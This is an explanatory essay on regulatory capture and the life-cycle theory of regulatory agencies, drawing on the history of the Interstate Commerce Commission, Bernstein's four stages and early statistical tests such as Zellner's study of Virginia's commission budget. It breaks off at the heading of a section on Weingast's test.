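# Dynamic capture and the life-cycle theory of regulatory agencies

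## What regulatory capture is and why an agency's age might matter

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly diverts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The life-cycle theory of regulatory agencies holds that an agency starts out zealous, passes through predictable stages, and in old age becomes passive and serves the firms it oversees. The political scientist Marver Bernstein described those stages in 1955. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, formalised the idea with a mathematical model of dynamic capture, which grows out of repeated dealings between an agency and a firm rather than a single bargain. The theory bears on whether governments should close, rebuild or restaff their agencies on a schedule, even when nobody has found anything wrong with them.

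### A legislature, a regulator and a firm

A regulatory agency is a public body that makes or enforces rules for private firms. It may license firms, inspect them, cap their prices or punish them for breaking the rules. In many places, for example, a single company owns the electricity wires into every home, so customers cannot switch to a rival, and the company could charge far more than supply costs. The legislature therefore creates a commission, whose staff examine the company's books, estimate the cost of supply, and approve a price that covers that cost and a reasonable profit.

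Economists describe this arrangement as a hierarchy of three parties. The political principal, which is the legislature or government, creates the agency and sets its rules, and the agency regulates the firm. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, uses a model of this kind to explain how firms gain influence. Its key assumption is that the parties have different information. The firm knows its own costs, and the regulator can find out a good deal about them. The legislature knows little beyond what the regulator reports, which makes the regulator worth influencing.

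Suppose the company sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year and each costs 8 cents to supply. If the regulator certifies a cost of 10 cents, the company collects an extra $20 million a year. That sum is the stake, meaning what a firm gains if the regulator hides or softens a finding. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, showed that a principal who expects capture will reduce the stakes, in particular through pricing schemes that let the firm keep less of any cost saving. These schemes also give the firm less reason to look for savings.

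With $20 million at issue, the company might offer the regulator a payment or a well-paid job in return for leniency. No court will enforce this kind of hidden bargain, called a side-contract. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that the firm can therefore offer only an informal promise, and a regulator who sees no guarantee that the firm will keep it may refuse the deal.

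Repeated dealings can take the place of the guarantee. If the reward costs the company $12 million a year, it keeps $8 million of the stake. A company that accepts the leniency and then withholds the reward saves $12 million at once but loses $8 million in every later year, because no regulator will trust it again. Whether cheating pays depends on the company's discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff one period later. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents today and a dollar the year after as 81 cents. The later losses are then worth $72 million today, so the company pays the reward. With a factor of 0.5 they are worth only $8 million, so it cheats. A bargain is self-enforcing when each side keeps it because breaking it would lose that side more in future dealings than it would gain now. De Chiara and Schwarz reach the same conclusion in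 their model, where the firm's promise is not credible if the two sides meet only once or if the firm is too impatient.

### When a favourable decision counts as capture

People often use "capture" for any decision that pleases an industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume of studies that they edited, use it more strictly. On their definition, capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

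- state an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

In the electricity example, a price of 10 cents does not by itself prove capture. The critic has to show that a lower price would have served the public, that the commission moved away from it, and that the company worked to cause that move.

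A decision that favours industry can have several explanations other than capture, some of them innocent. One is that everyone wanted the same thing. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which then regulated US broadcasting, declined to open more of the radio spectrum to stations, and later writers treated the refusal as a classic favour to established broadcasters. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of capture, as Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Every major interest group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, supported the refusal, while the broadcasters themselves were split. Wallach notes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the volume, that some of the strongest support for expansion came from broadcasters.

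In other cases the push comes from the principal. The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling in the United States until the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and some of its officials took bribes and excessive gifts. But Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency found that voters and elected legislators also wanted more energy production, and that legislators had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. Similarly, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably affected mine safety enforcement, beyond the influence of the mining companies. When an elected government favours business, replacing the regulator will not cure lenient enforcement.

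Regulators' decisions can also favour industry because they depend on companies for information. Nolan McCarty's model, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, covers fields so complex that regulators need specialised knowledge from the companies they oversee. Policy in these fields may favour industry even though the regulators are pursuing the public interest, and the public may still be better off than under a ban or no regulation.

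The test is hard to pass, mostly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That makes the claim checkable, but it doesn't help when the statute itself was the industry's work. Wallach calls the definition exceptionally demanding and says some of the volume's own chapters fall short of it. One of them infers capture at the US Department of Transportation from heavy and consistently successful industry lobbying, without specifying what the public interest required. Even the case Carpenter and Moss consider closest to fully proven, the board that used to control entry into the US airline business, lacks firm evidence about the industry's role in the shift. They accept that their standard may miss some real capture, and they prefer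 that error because they think false accusations are far more common.

Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, and strong if it leaves the public worse off. For example, if a regulation brings benefits of 100 and costs 60, capture that causes a loss of 20 is weak, and capture that causes a loss of 50 is strong. They suspect that strong capture is rare. If they are right, showing that an old agency favors its industry is not enough to show that the legislature should abolish it.

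Capture can also work in different directions. Mid-century writers worried mainly that established firms would use regulators to keep competitors out, as when a commission refuses a licence to a rival electricity supplier. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, as when a commission stops checking a supplier's books. The passive old agency that the life-cycle theory describes could be captured in either way.

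### What "agencies age" can mean

People have suspected that agencies change with age for nearly as long as the United States has had federal regulation. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator. Olney argued that such commissions lean more toward the railroads' view as they get older. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted. Olney also did not explain why age should have this effect. Later writers have offered at least three reasons, often without distinguishing between them.

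Public support for an agency fades when the reform movement that won it loses interest. In *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, Weingast (1978) argues that legislators back strict regulation while the movement is active because it rewards them at elections. Once it disbands, only the industry still rewards them on the issue, so they let policy shift in its favour. The economist Anthony Downs described a similar rise and fall in public attention in 1972, from "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm" through a growing awareness of costs to gradual boredom. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a study of Downs's idea, reports that organisational activity peaks during the peak of public concern or just after it. This timing fits the claim that agencies become less active as public concern falls, but it doesn't show whose interests a less active agency serves.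 By Carpenter and Moss's test, fading support is neglect rather than capture until the industry acts to exploit it.

**Regulator and firm learn to deal with each other.** The mechanism here is a self-enforcing bargain, and a new regulator has no reason to trust the firm's promises until it has seen the firm keep them. The bargain can continue after an official leaves. De Chiara and Schwarz note that when a firm hires a lenient official, later regulators can see the reward, whereas a bribe has to stay secret. Familiarity can also influence regulators without any bargain. James Kwak, another contributor to the Carpenter and Moss volume, describes regulators who come to identify with the firms' staff, defer to high-status executives, or avoid conflict with people they meet face to face. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only where firms set out to produce it. Long acquaintance can also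 be useful, since it is one way for a regulator to learn how an industry works.

**Rules accumulate until the agency is rigid.** Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, proposed that bureaus have predictable life cycles, although they rarely die. As they age, they become more efficient, write more extensive rules, care more about maintaining their own structure than about doing their job well, and become harder to move. Downs offered this as a hypothesis, without evidence, in a paper that condensed a book. Agencies can become rigid without firms doing anything, so rigidity alone is not capture, though the two are easy to confuse. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms stopped asking for changes to US workplace cotton dust standards once they complied with them, and he presumed that these firms valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and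 Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or broad public support could equally explain why the standards lasted.

All three accounts assume that the agency changed sides, but it may have served the industry from the start. Weingast calls this the cartel-by-design thesis. Producers who want to escape competition persuade politicians to create an agency that will manage the market for them, and it does so from its first day. The end point is the same as in the life-cycle theory. Weingast cites the political scientist Grant McConnell, who found that agencies founded by progressive reformers and agencies organised by the regulated groups themselves came to accommodate their industries in much the same way. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two theories by studying an agency only in middle age, and have to track who benefits over its entire life.

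The four explanations lead one to expect different things:

| Explanation | In the early years | What later change should follow | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public support fades | Strict, on behalf of the reformers | The attention of voters and legislators, for all firms at once | A scandal or a new movement |
| Regulator and firm learn to deal | Strict or wary, because trust is lacking | How long and how often the regulator deals with a particular firm | New officials who cannot rely on the firm's past conduct |
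| Rules accumulate | Flexible and improvised | The agency's own age, whichever firms it oversees | Clearing out rules or rebuilding the agency |
| Served the industry from birth | Already favourable to the industry | No drift from strictness to favour | A new statute |

In practice the first three explanations are hard to separate, because public interest fades, officials and firms get to know each other better, and rules accumulate over the same years. Cases are more informative when these changes happen at different rates, as when an old agency takes on an unfamiliar industry, or when a new agency's staff have dealt with the same firms for years in earlier jobs. Scandals are less informative because they revive public attention but often bring in new officials too, so a return to strictness afterwards would fit either of the first two explanations.

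In 1955 Bernstein described the stages of an agency's life, drawing on the experience of US commissions since 1887. Critics disputed these stages in the 1970s and ran the first statistical tests. In the middle of that decade, legislatures began experimenting with laws that end an agency on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and they later abolished or split several agencies. Martimort published his model in 1999, and economists have since extended the theory of repeated dealings and looked for its effects in practice. Since 2023 several governments have founded AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models or study their risks. These institutes are young, so their founders can still decide what to do about ageing before it sets in.

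## The Interstate Commerce Commission and Bernstein's four stages, 1887 to 1955

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to stop railroads from abusing their monopoly power. Farmers had faced excessive and discriminatory freight rates, and merchants who shipped by rail were equally dissatisfied. Some states had tried to regulate the railroads until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1886. The ICC became the model for the independent regulatory commission, a type of US agency that is led by several commissioners with fixed terms and is partly outside the president's control. By the 1950s it was also the standard example of an agency in decline. *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington 1952) explains in detail how it declined.

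Samuel Huntington, a political scientist then teaching at Harvard, started from the idea that an agency survives only while its political supporters outweigh its opponents. Supporters win it money and legal powers and protect it from abolition. When the groups around an agency gain or lose strength, it has to find new allies. An agency that doesn't gradually declines, a condition he called marasmus, the medical term for wasting of the body.

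### How the commission changed allies

The commission was weak for its first two decades. Railroads resisted it, and the courts ruled against it in a series of cases in the 1890s. The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that the railroads had wanted federal regulation all along. In 1906 farmers and shippers, with President Theodore Roosevelt's help, secured the Hepburn Act, which let the commission set maximum rates. When the railroads first asked for a general increase, in 1911, the commission refused, and over the next few years it rejected further requests or granted only a small part of them. *The Rise of the Interstate Commerce Commission*, a 1915 article in the Yale Law Journal, warned that without legal restraint the great railroads could cause a famine by raising rates.

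The coalition that supported the commission broke up after the First World War, partly because the commission had ended the worst discrimination and shippers had less reason to stay organised. Cities were growing, which reduced farmers' political influence, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge had little interest in restricting business. The commission had also taken on more tasks that required the railroads' cooperation. In Huntington's account, it therefore turned to railroad managers for the support that farmers and shippers no longer provided.

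At the same time, Congress passed the Transportation Act of 1920, which required the commission to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a fair return on their capital. Some of the commission's later generosity to them was therefore required by law and would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test.

### What the railroads gave and what they received

By the late 1930s the railroads were praising their regulator and defending it in Congress. In 1950 the president proposed to concentrate administrative authority at each of several commissions, including the ICC, in a chairman he would choose. Railroad witnesses dominated the Senate hearings on the ICC plan, and the Senate blocked it by 66 votes to 13 but let nearly identical plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission go ahead. Huntington concluded that railroad support had saved the ICC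 from a change that five other commissions had to accept. His footnote shows that he overstated this a little, since the Senate also narrowly blocked the Federal Communications Commission plan that day.

The railroads also campaigned to widen the commission's powers, particularly over their competitors. In 1932 the commission acknowledged that shippers were not asking for protection from trucking companies' charges. The demand came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted the government to set minimum charges for trucks. The commission backed regulation anyway. Most truckers opposed it at first, as did the main farm organisations, but Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935. In 1940 Congress also put barges and coastal shipping under the commission, again over the objections of most of those carriers.

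For the price of this support, Huntington looked first at freight rates. He compared an index of rates with an index of wholesale prices, setting both at 100 for 1913:

| Period | Freight rates | Wholesale prices | Rates relative to prices, compared with 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 to 1929 | about 165 | about 140 | 18% higher |
| 1945 | 174 | 152 | 15% higher |
| 1949 | 231 | 222 | 4% higher |
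| 1950 | 230 | 231 | 1% lower |

Huntington called the gap between the two lines a "graphic measure of the price of railroad support". In 1932, when wholesale prices were more than 30% below their 1929 level, the commission raised freight rates slightly. After 1946 it approved one increase after another, but prices rose so fast that it could not keep the gap open. Huntington counted even these increases as a favour to the railroads, since regulated prices usually lag far behind sudden inflation.

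The comparison has two weaknesses. Railroads have large fixed costs, so each ton costs more to carry when traffic falls, and a regulator that owed the industry a fair return might have kept rates up in a depression without any bargain. The base year, 1913, is also a problem because the commission was then refusing most rate increases. If those refusals had pushed rates too low, part of the later gap was a correction. The historian Albro Martin argued in a 1971 book that the refusals had starved the railroads of capital and begun their long decline. McCraw (1975), in *Regulation in America*, a review of the literature on regulatory commissions, replied that Martin had given too little weight to competition from trucks, cars and airlines.

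Huntington's evidence on trucks and barges is stronger because it shows the commission applying different rules to competing firms. From 1937 to 1940 the commission made truckers, but not railroads, prove that a competitive rate cut was justified. Congress made the two sets of legal provisions identical in 1938, but the commission carried on as before. It also required truckers to cover their full costs, while it often let railroads charge only the extra cost of a shipment. If a load adds $60 to a carrier's running costs and its share of the fixed costs is $40, a trucker had to charge at least $100, while a railroad could often charge $60.

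Water carriers did no better. The law forbade railroads to charge more for a short haul than for a longer one on the same route, unless the commission made an exception. Between 1930 and 1934 the railroads filed 136 requests for exceptions so that they could undercut shipping. By April 1935 the commission had granted 88 and refused 19, with the rest still pending. The coastal fleet shrank from 235 vessels in 1939 to 78 in 1949, although the war, which suspended the service, caused much of the decline.

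The commission also shielded agreements among the railroads. In 1932 the major western railroads agreed on a joint system for settling disputes over rates. Some commissioners knew of the agreement, but for eleven years the commission did not examine its terms closely or make the railroads file it. The Justice Department learned of it in 1943 and asked for a copy, and two weeks later the railroads cancelled it. The commission then lobbied for a law that would let it exempt such agreements from the antitrust laws, and Congress passed one in 1948 over the president's veto.

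This evidence makes a fairly good case for capture in the strict sense. From 1940 Congress had an explicit policy of "fair and impartial regulation of all modes of transportation", so Huntington could use a statute as his measure of the public interest. The commission repeatedly departed from this policy, and the railroads had worked openly for that result. But although Huntington cited dozens of decisions that favoured railroads, he rarely said what share of all decisions they made up, and some of his evidence came from complaints by truckers and shipping lines. The favouritism also had limits. Truckers won a separate bureau within the commission in 1935, and within a few years this new unit of an old agency was cooperating with them so closely that the railroads complained.

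### Huntington's diagnosis and his remedy

Huntington saw four signs of decline. The commission had alienated every interest group except the railroads and a few large shippers, it was at odds with other government agencies, it was bending the law away from what Congress intended, and it had become passive. He wrote that it had no transport policy beyond giving the railroads what they wanted, and that in 1950 a new office in the Commerce Department had begun to take over its leading role. The Supreme Court upheld the commission in about 93% of the relevant cases from 1936 to 1940, but in only 74% from 1946 to 1950. He also described its budget and staff as stationary or shrinking, though by his own figures staff fell by only about 5% between the fiscal years 1947 and 1950, and appropriations rose by about 8% in cash terms.

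Huntington blamed the commission's decline on its loyalty to the railroads as they shrank and trucks and aircraft grew, not on its age. He considered its alignment with the railroads after 1918 a successful adaptation, because they were then the strongest group in transport. On this account, a captured agency is safe as long as its industry is powerful.

Huntington wanted Congress to abolish the ICC as an independent agency. He argued that independence exists to keep a regulator impartial, so a commission that depends on one industry has no claim to it. He proposed three commissions, for rail, road and water, inside the Commerce Department and under the general policy guidance of its secretary. When a critic named Williams objected in 1953, Huntington replied in *The ICC Re-examined* that Williams had challenged only the move to the Commerce Department and had not defended the existence of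 the commission as such. A more basic problem was that each new commission would again have faced a single industry, with only the secretary to counterbalance it. Huntington also predicted that continued bias towards the railroads must eventually lead to the ICC's replacement, though Congress did not abolish it until 1995.

### Bernstein's four stages

Bernstein (1955) generalized from this kind of history in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*. His chapter on the life cycle of regulatory commissions divides that cycle into gestation, youth, maturity and old age.

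Gestation begins before the agency exists, when organised groups press the legislature to act against some abuse. The law they win is usually unclear, so the first commissioners have to decide what their job is. Because they cannot tell which decisions the courts will uphold, they protect themselves with strict, court-like procedures. For the ICC, this stage would cover the campaigns before 1887 and perhaps part of the long struggle with the courts that followed.

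In its youth, the commission has what Bernstein called an "aggressive, crusading spirit". The public is still paying attention, and the commissioners want the public's respect. They open cases on their own initiative and experiment with new ways of regulating. This period is short and ends as the public stops paying attention to the abuses that prompted the law.

Bernstein called the third stage "maturity: the process of devitalization". With the reformers gone, the commission finds it hard to keep its budget unless the regulated industry speaks up for it, and harder still to gain new powers. Officials worry less about pursuing firms and more about getting money from the legislature's appropriations committees. They settle into standard procedures, and supervising the industry becomes routine.

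In old age, the last of Bernstein's four stages, the commission enters "debility and decline". It protects the status quo in its industry. Cases pile up, and budget cuts leave it without the staff to clear them. Bernstein set no length for this stage, which can last until lawmakers intervene.

Agencies go through this sequence because the reform coalition dissolves while the industry stays involved. In the earlier electricity example, an overcharge of $20 million a year spread over a million households would cost each household $20 a year. Few people would follow a commission's hearings for that sum once the original scandal was over, but the company, with $20 million a year at stake, would attend all of them.

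In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner objected to Bernstein's biological metaphor. A person grows old and dies without anyone attacking them, he pointed out, whereas Bernstein was describing agencies that firms take over. Posner uses "capture" to mean that the firms have "made war on the regulatory agency and won". Neither image fits the ICC well. Its commissioners needed support and the railroads offered it, which looks more like an exchange than a conquest.

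The ICC's history also fits the four stages less neatly than its reputation suggests. The commission was weakest in its first two decades and strictest towards the railroads between 1906 and 1918, when it was 19 to 31 years old. Bernstein's scheme can accommodate this because a new law can restart the cycle, which would make 1906 the start of a second youth. But if old age has no fixed length and any new law may restart the cycle, almost any alternation of strict and lenient periods will fit the theory. Testing it would require specifying in advance how long each stage lasts or which laws restart the cycle.

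### Independence and renewal

Bernstein thought lawmakers could reverse a commission's decline. They might replace the old commission with a new one, but more probably they would give the existing one fresh powers to deal with some new abuse, along with a larger budget and perhaps a new division. The commission would then begin to age again.

The ICC's record suggests that it matters who asks for an agency's new powers. Farmers and shippers fought for the Hepburn Act, which revived the commission in 1906. The laws of 1935 and 1940 also widened its jurisdiction, but the railroads had campaigned for them, and the commission used its new authority in the railroads' favour.

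Bernstein also doubted that independence protected a commission from pressure. Supporters of the commission form argued that regulation needed experts, steady policy and distance from politics. *The Regulatory Process* (1961) replied that regulation is political whatever its legal form, and that treating it as a matter for neutral specialists neglected "the need for political leadership to protect the integrity of a regulatory program". A commission outside the president's control can easily be left without a political leader to defend it. Bernstein added that recent presidents had given little thought to appointing strong commissioners, and that commissions seemed to attract more and sharper criticism than ordinary departments. He wrote that there was little evidence for the claims made on their behalf.

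His suggestions for improvement concerned the design of regulation more than the age of the regulator. He proposed that regulation is more likely to work when:

- it relies little on coercion and gives firms some incentive to comply
- political leaders actively support it
- the industry keeps some competition
- its legal goals have an accepted meaning
- a licence or permit is not worth an excessive amount to the firm that receives it.

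The last condition anticipates Laffont and Tirole's advice to reduce the stake. Bernstein applied the same thinking to television, where the Federal Communications Commission chose between rival applicants for very valuable licences. He thought that urging the commissioners to be bolder would achieve little, and that a new policy was needed to avoid the difficulty. He offered all these conditions as a hypothesis for others to test.

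### The evidence behind the theory

Bernstein based the life cycle on the histories of US commissions. He did not measure strictness, budgets or decisions across agencies at comparable ages, and he had no comparison group of agencies that had aged without losing their zeal. The history of one commission cannot show whether age caused the change. The ICC grew older after 1918, but those years also brought a new statute, less sympathetic presidents, weaker farm groups and the first serious competition from trucks. McCraw groups Bernstein and Huntington with other critics of the commissions, but notes that political scientists were far from a consensus about regulation in the mid-1950s.

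By 1961 Bernstein was making a similar complaint about his own field. He observed that writers had "freely generalized" that regulated industries were good at capturing their regulators, and that the idea had gained some of its credibility through repetition. In-depth studies of industry influence on particular agencies were rare. He called for research comparing programmes, and warned that it would often be hard to separate a regulator's effect on an industry from everything else happening to it.

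Bernstein had begun comparing seven federal programmes, including vaccine licensing, nuclear reactor safety, the registration of new securities and one part of the ICC's work on trucking. The early results did not point simply to capture. In vaccine licensing and securities registration, officials and firms had closely aligned interests, and Bernstein thought this had probably given the regulators a clearer idea of their public purpose. No company wants to sell an unsafe vaccine, he reasoned, although a company may still want to spend less on safety than the public would choose. He set out seven hypotheses and a long list of factors for researchers to examine, from the structure of the industry to crises and political leadership, but the list did not include the agency's age.

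## Objections and first statistical tests, 1971 to 1978

In the 1970s scholars began to ask whether Bernstein's stages explained anything. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, argued that they did not. He accepted that agencies often serve organised interests, but objected that Bernstein, Huntington and a few other political scientists had described a sequence of decline without giving any reason to expect it. Others tried to supply a reason, and two doctoral students used data on agency budgets to test the life-cycle theory.

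### Posner's objections

Posner saw no reason why the regulated industry should be the only group able to win an agency over, since the industry's customers also care about the outcome. In the earlier electricity example, a household loses too little to fight the overcharge. But a factory that bought a tenth of the company's billion kilowatt-hours would overpay by $2 million a year and could afford a lawyer at every hearing.

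He also asked why, in this theory, industries capture existing agencies but never obtain new ones designed to help them, and why an industry strong enough to take over an agency meant to control it could not have stopped Congress from creating that agency. Bernstein's account partly answers the second question. The reform coalition is strongest when the law passes and later falls apart, so an industry that lost the vote in Congress can still prevail in the agency's hearings fifteen years later. That doesn't explain why large customers, who have lasting reasons to stay involved, should leave along with the reformers.

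Posner also disliked the metaphor of conquest. He thought agencies and firms were better understood as bargaining with each other, usually implicitly. By 2014 he had accepted the metaphor.

He then listed three bodies of evidence against the theory. The first concerned agencies that never had an early period of zealous regulation. He argued that railroads supported the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 because it banned the price discrimination that was undermining their cartels. Later amendments such as the Hepburn Act of 1906 were harder on the railroads, so the commission had moved in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

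The record of the commission's first years is less clear than this suggests. Weingast reviewed a study by Spann and Erickson, who found that charges for short hauls fell after the act while charges for long hauls rose, with a net loss to the economy. They concluded that the general public could not have been behind the law. Weingast replied that nobody had claimed it was. Farmers, who made up most of the US population in the 1880s, had campaigned against high short-haul rates and may well have gained. He also cited work by Thomas Ulen suggesting that an upswing in business would have revived the railroads' cartel even without a commission.

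Weingast made a similar point about airlines. William Jordan had found that fares were higher in regulated markets than in unregulated ones, and took this as a sign that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938, existed to protect producers. But in Jordan's data the gap was negligible in the late 1940s and appeared only about a decade later. That timing is more consistent with an agency that came to serve the airlines over time than with one that served them from the start, although a gap in fares does not show why the board changed.

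Posner's second body of evidence came from agencies that regulate competing industries. The ICC oversaw railroads, truckers and barge lines, and the Federal Communications Commission oversaw both the telephone companies and Western Union. The theory does not predict which competitor an agency will favour. Huntington argued that the ICC sided with the strongest group in transport, but his explanation depends on political alliances and not on the agency's age.

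Finally, Posner pointed to agencies that promoted the interests of customers over those of the regulated firms. He had argued in 1971 that regulators often make firms supply some customers below cost and recover the loss from others. Zellner's *The Behavior of Regulatory Commissions* (1974) gave an example from the airlines. Passengers flying from Roanoke to Warm Springs in rural Virginia, most of whom were going to an elegant ski resort, paid the same fare per mile as passengers flying from New York to Washington, although the busier New York route cost less to serve.

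The economist George Stigler had proposed a rival theory in 1971 that treats regulation as a product governments supply to politically effective groups. On this view, an agency does not have to begin with pure intentions, and groups other than the regulated firms can capture it. Posner considered this the most promising approach but called it "still so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". He knew of only three studies that had really tested it, and only one, on weight limits for trucks, clearly supported it.

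He also criticised how researchers chose their cases. They studied trucking, airlines and railroads because their regulators looked captured from a distance, and ignored industries that had tried and failed to get favourable regulation. The same criticism applies to Bernstein's case histories.

### Three accounts of what happens after the founding

Posner did see one way to derive a life cycle from ordinary economic assumptions. He and Isaac Ehrlich had compared a legislature to a firm whose costs rise very steeply with output. Passing a law requires a large group of people to negotiate, and adding members to share the work makes the negotiation harder. As its business grows, the legislature therefore delegates more to agencies and supervises each one less. It creates an agency when it cares strongly about a problem, but later it no longer has time to check what the agency is doing.

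In this version the decline depends on how busy the legislature is. It can happen without any action by firms and without the agency's officials growing timid or friendly. The account implies that supervision of all agencies will get worse as the economy becomes larger and more complex, but not that a neglected agency will favour its industry. Posner admitted that the evidence might not distinguish this account, in which agencies have honest aims but poor supervision, from some versions of capture.

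Sabatier (1975), in *Social movements and regulatory agencies*, accepted Bernstein's view that agencies decay when the groups supporting regulation disappear, but disputed that those groups must disappear. Drawing on case studies, he asked when an agency is likely to build a supportive constituency, and when that constituency can monitor policy and help keep it from slipping after the wider public has lost interest. His subtitle described the theory as "less pessimistic". If he was right, an agency's decline depends partly on what it does in its early years, and two agencies of the same age could develop very differently.

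The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which began work in 1973, shows how an agency might try this and what it costs. Weingast explains that the commission normally had to invite outside groups to write its safety standards, and could contribute to their expenses. At first it paid only part of the cost. Consumers Union, a non-profit organisation that tests products, lost so much money helping to write a standard for power lawn mowers that its Washington director doubted it would volunteer again. The commissioners later asked Congress for $1 million to help cover such expenses. One of them estimated that a consumer group would need $150,000 to $200,000 in support, and warned that without it only industry groups would take part.

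Weingast wanted a mechanism that could also work in reverse. He argued in his thesis that Bernstein noticed the link between an agency's policy and its political support but never specified how one affects the other. In Weingast's model, legislators follow electoral rewards and represent districts full of regulated producers, districts with only consumers, or mixed districts. While a reform movement is strong, members from consumer and mixed districts favour strict regulation. Creating an agency takes a majority of the relevant committee and then a majority of the whole legislature, but the committee alone can steer the agency once it exists.

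This difference helps answer Posner's question of why an industry that can capture an agency could not prevent its creation. To block the law, the industry needs a majority in the committee or the legislature while the public is aroused, but to influence the agency later it needs only the committee, when few voters are paying attention. By then members from consumer districts have left for committees that matter more to their voters, and members from producer districts have more reason to join.

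The model also explains why legislators would keep a captured agency. Suppose a member from a producer district loses 5 points of electoral support under strict enforcement and 1 point under lenient enforcement. Colleagues with factories in their districts also want leniency, and in return they offer help on their committees worth 3 points. The member gains 2 points overall by arranging leniency in exchange for this help, compared with zero from abolishing the agency. A member from a consumer district, whose voters no longer care, gains nothing from strict enforcement or abolition but can still gain 3 points from the same trade. Both members therefore prefer a lenient agency to no agency.

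If voters take up the issue again, the same incentives lead the committee to push the agency back towards consumers. Weingast called this the political cycles model. It predicts what should happen once a new movement forms, which makes it easier to test than Bernstein's cycle, but it doesn't predict when one will form. Weingast treated that as largely a matter of outside events.

### Zellner's test in Virginia

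Zellner ran his test on the Virginia State Corporation Commission, using 34 observations of its budget from 1905 to 1971. Virginia's constitutional convention of 1901 and 1902 had designed the commission to control the railroads. An earlier railroad commission had been able to do little more than supervise and recommend.

He took the budget as a measure of the commission's vitality. On his reading of Bernstein, it should grow quickly in youth and then more and more slowly, without necessarily shrinking. He wrote this as

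ln B = b₀ − b₁/t

where B is the budget after adjusting for inflation, ln is the natural logarithm and t is time. The term b₁/t is large at first and then fades, so the budget rises towards a ceiling.

With age as the only explanatory variable, the estimate of b₁ was 2.84, more than four times its standard error of 0.68, and age accounted for 35% of the variation (R² = 0.35). Taken alone, this result looks like Bernstein's curve, with the budget at about 6% of its ceiling when t is 1, 75% when t is 10 and 92% when t is 34.

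Zellner then controlled for the state's revenue, measured by total state appropriations, and the commission's workload, measured by the assessed value of the firms it regulated. He also controlled for the number of areas in its jurisdiction, which started at 13, and for whether the year was after 1928, when commissioners could expect to keep their posts longer. The estimate for age fell to 0.15, with a standard error of 0.16, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Together, the variables explained 98% of the variation.

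| Explanation | Estimate in the full equation | Standard error | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (b₁) | 0.15 | 0.16 | No |
| State revenue | 0.58 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Value of regulated firms | 0.35 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Jurisdiction | −0.28 | 0.47 | No |
| Secure tenure after 1928 | 0.05 | 0.09 | No |

A 10% increase in state revenue was associated with an increase of nearly 6% in the commission's budget, and a 10% increase in the value of regulated firms with an increase of about 3.5%. The commission's budget grew because Virginia's government and economy grew. When Zellner also left out tenure, adding age to the other explanatory variables raised the share of variation explained only from 98.26% to 98.33%.

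Two of Zellner's findings bear on Bernstein's ideas about renewal. Bernstein expected new powers to bring a larger budget and revive an old commission, but in Virginia extra areas of jurisdiction had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence, because Zellner's count gave every new duty the same weight, however trivial. The commission should have been most visible to the public from 1919 to 1926, when voters elected the commissioners, but its budget was no larger in those years than the other explanations would predict.

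Zellner formally rejected Bernstein's theory, but his test required more than an effect of age. Long tenure also had to reduce the budget, new jurisdiction had to increase it, and workload had to matter more than revenue. The estimates for tenure and jurisdiction had the wrong signs, and revenue appeared to matter at least as much as workload. The wrong signs are weak evidence against the theory because neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. The workload requirement was Zellner's own inference about how a conscientious agency would behave. The results matched every prediction he drew from Stigler's theory, but these included the prediction that age and tenure would have no effect, and 34 observations will often fail to detect a real effect.

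Because the age term is 1/t, it drops from 1 to 0.1 over the first ten steps and changes little after that, so a handful of early observations supply most of the information about ageing. In the equation with age alone, each observation's error closely resembled the one before it (the Durbin-Watson statistic was 0.15, where 2 means no resemblance). This pattern usually makes an estimate look more certain than it is, which also weakens the 35% figure.

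A larger difficulty is that an agency's total budget may not measure its vitality. In Bernstein's third stage, a commission keeps its budget because the regulated industry supports it, and Zellner himself noted that firms often testify in favor of their regulator's appropriations. A growing budget could therefore reflect either an energetic agency or a captured one. If the life-cycle theory is correct, the budget may keep growing after the agency has lost its zeal.

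### Weingast's test on five federal agencies

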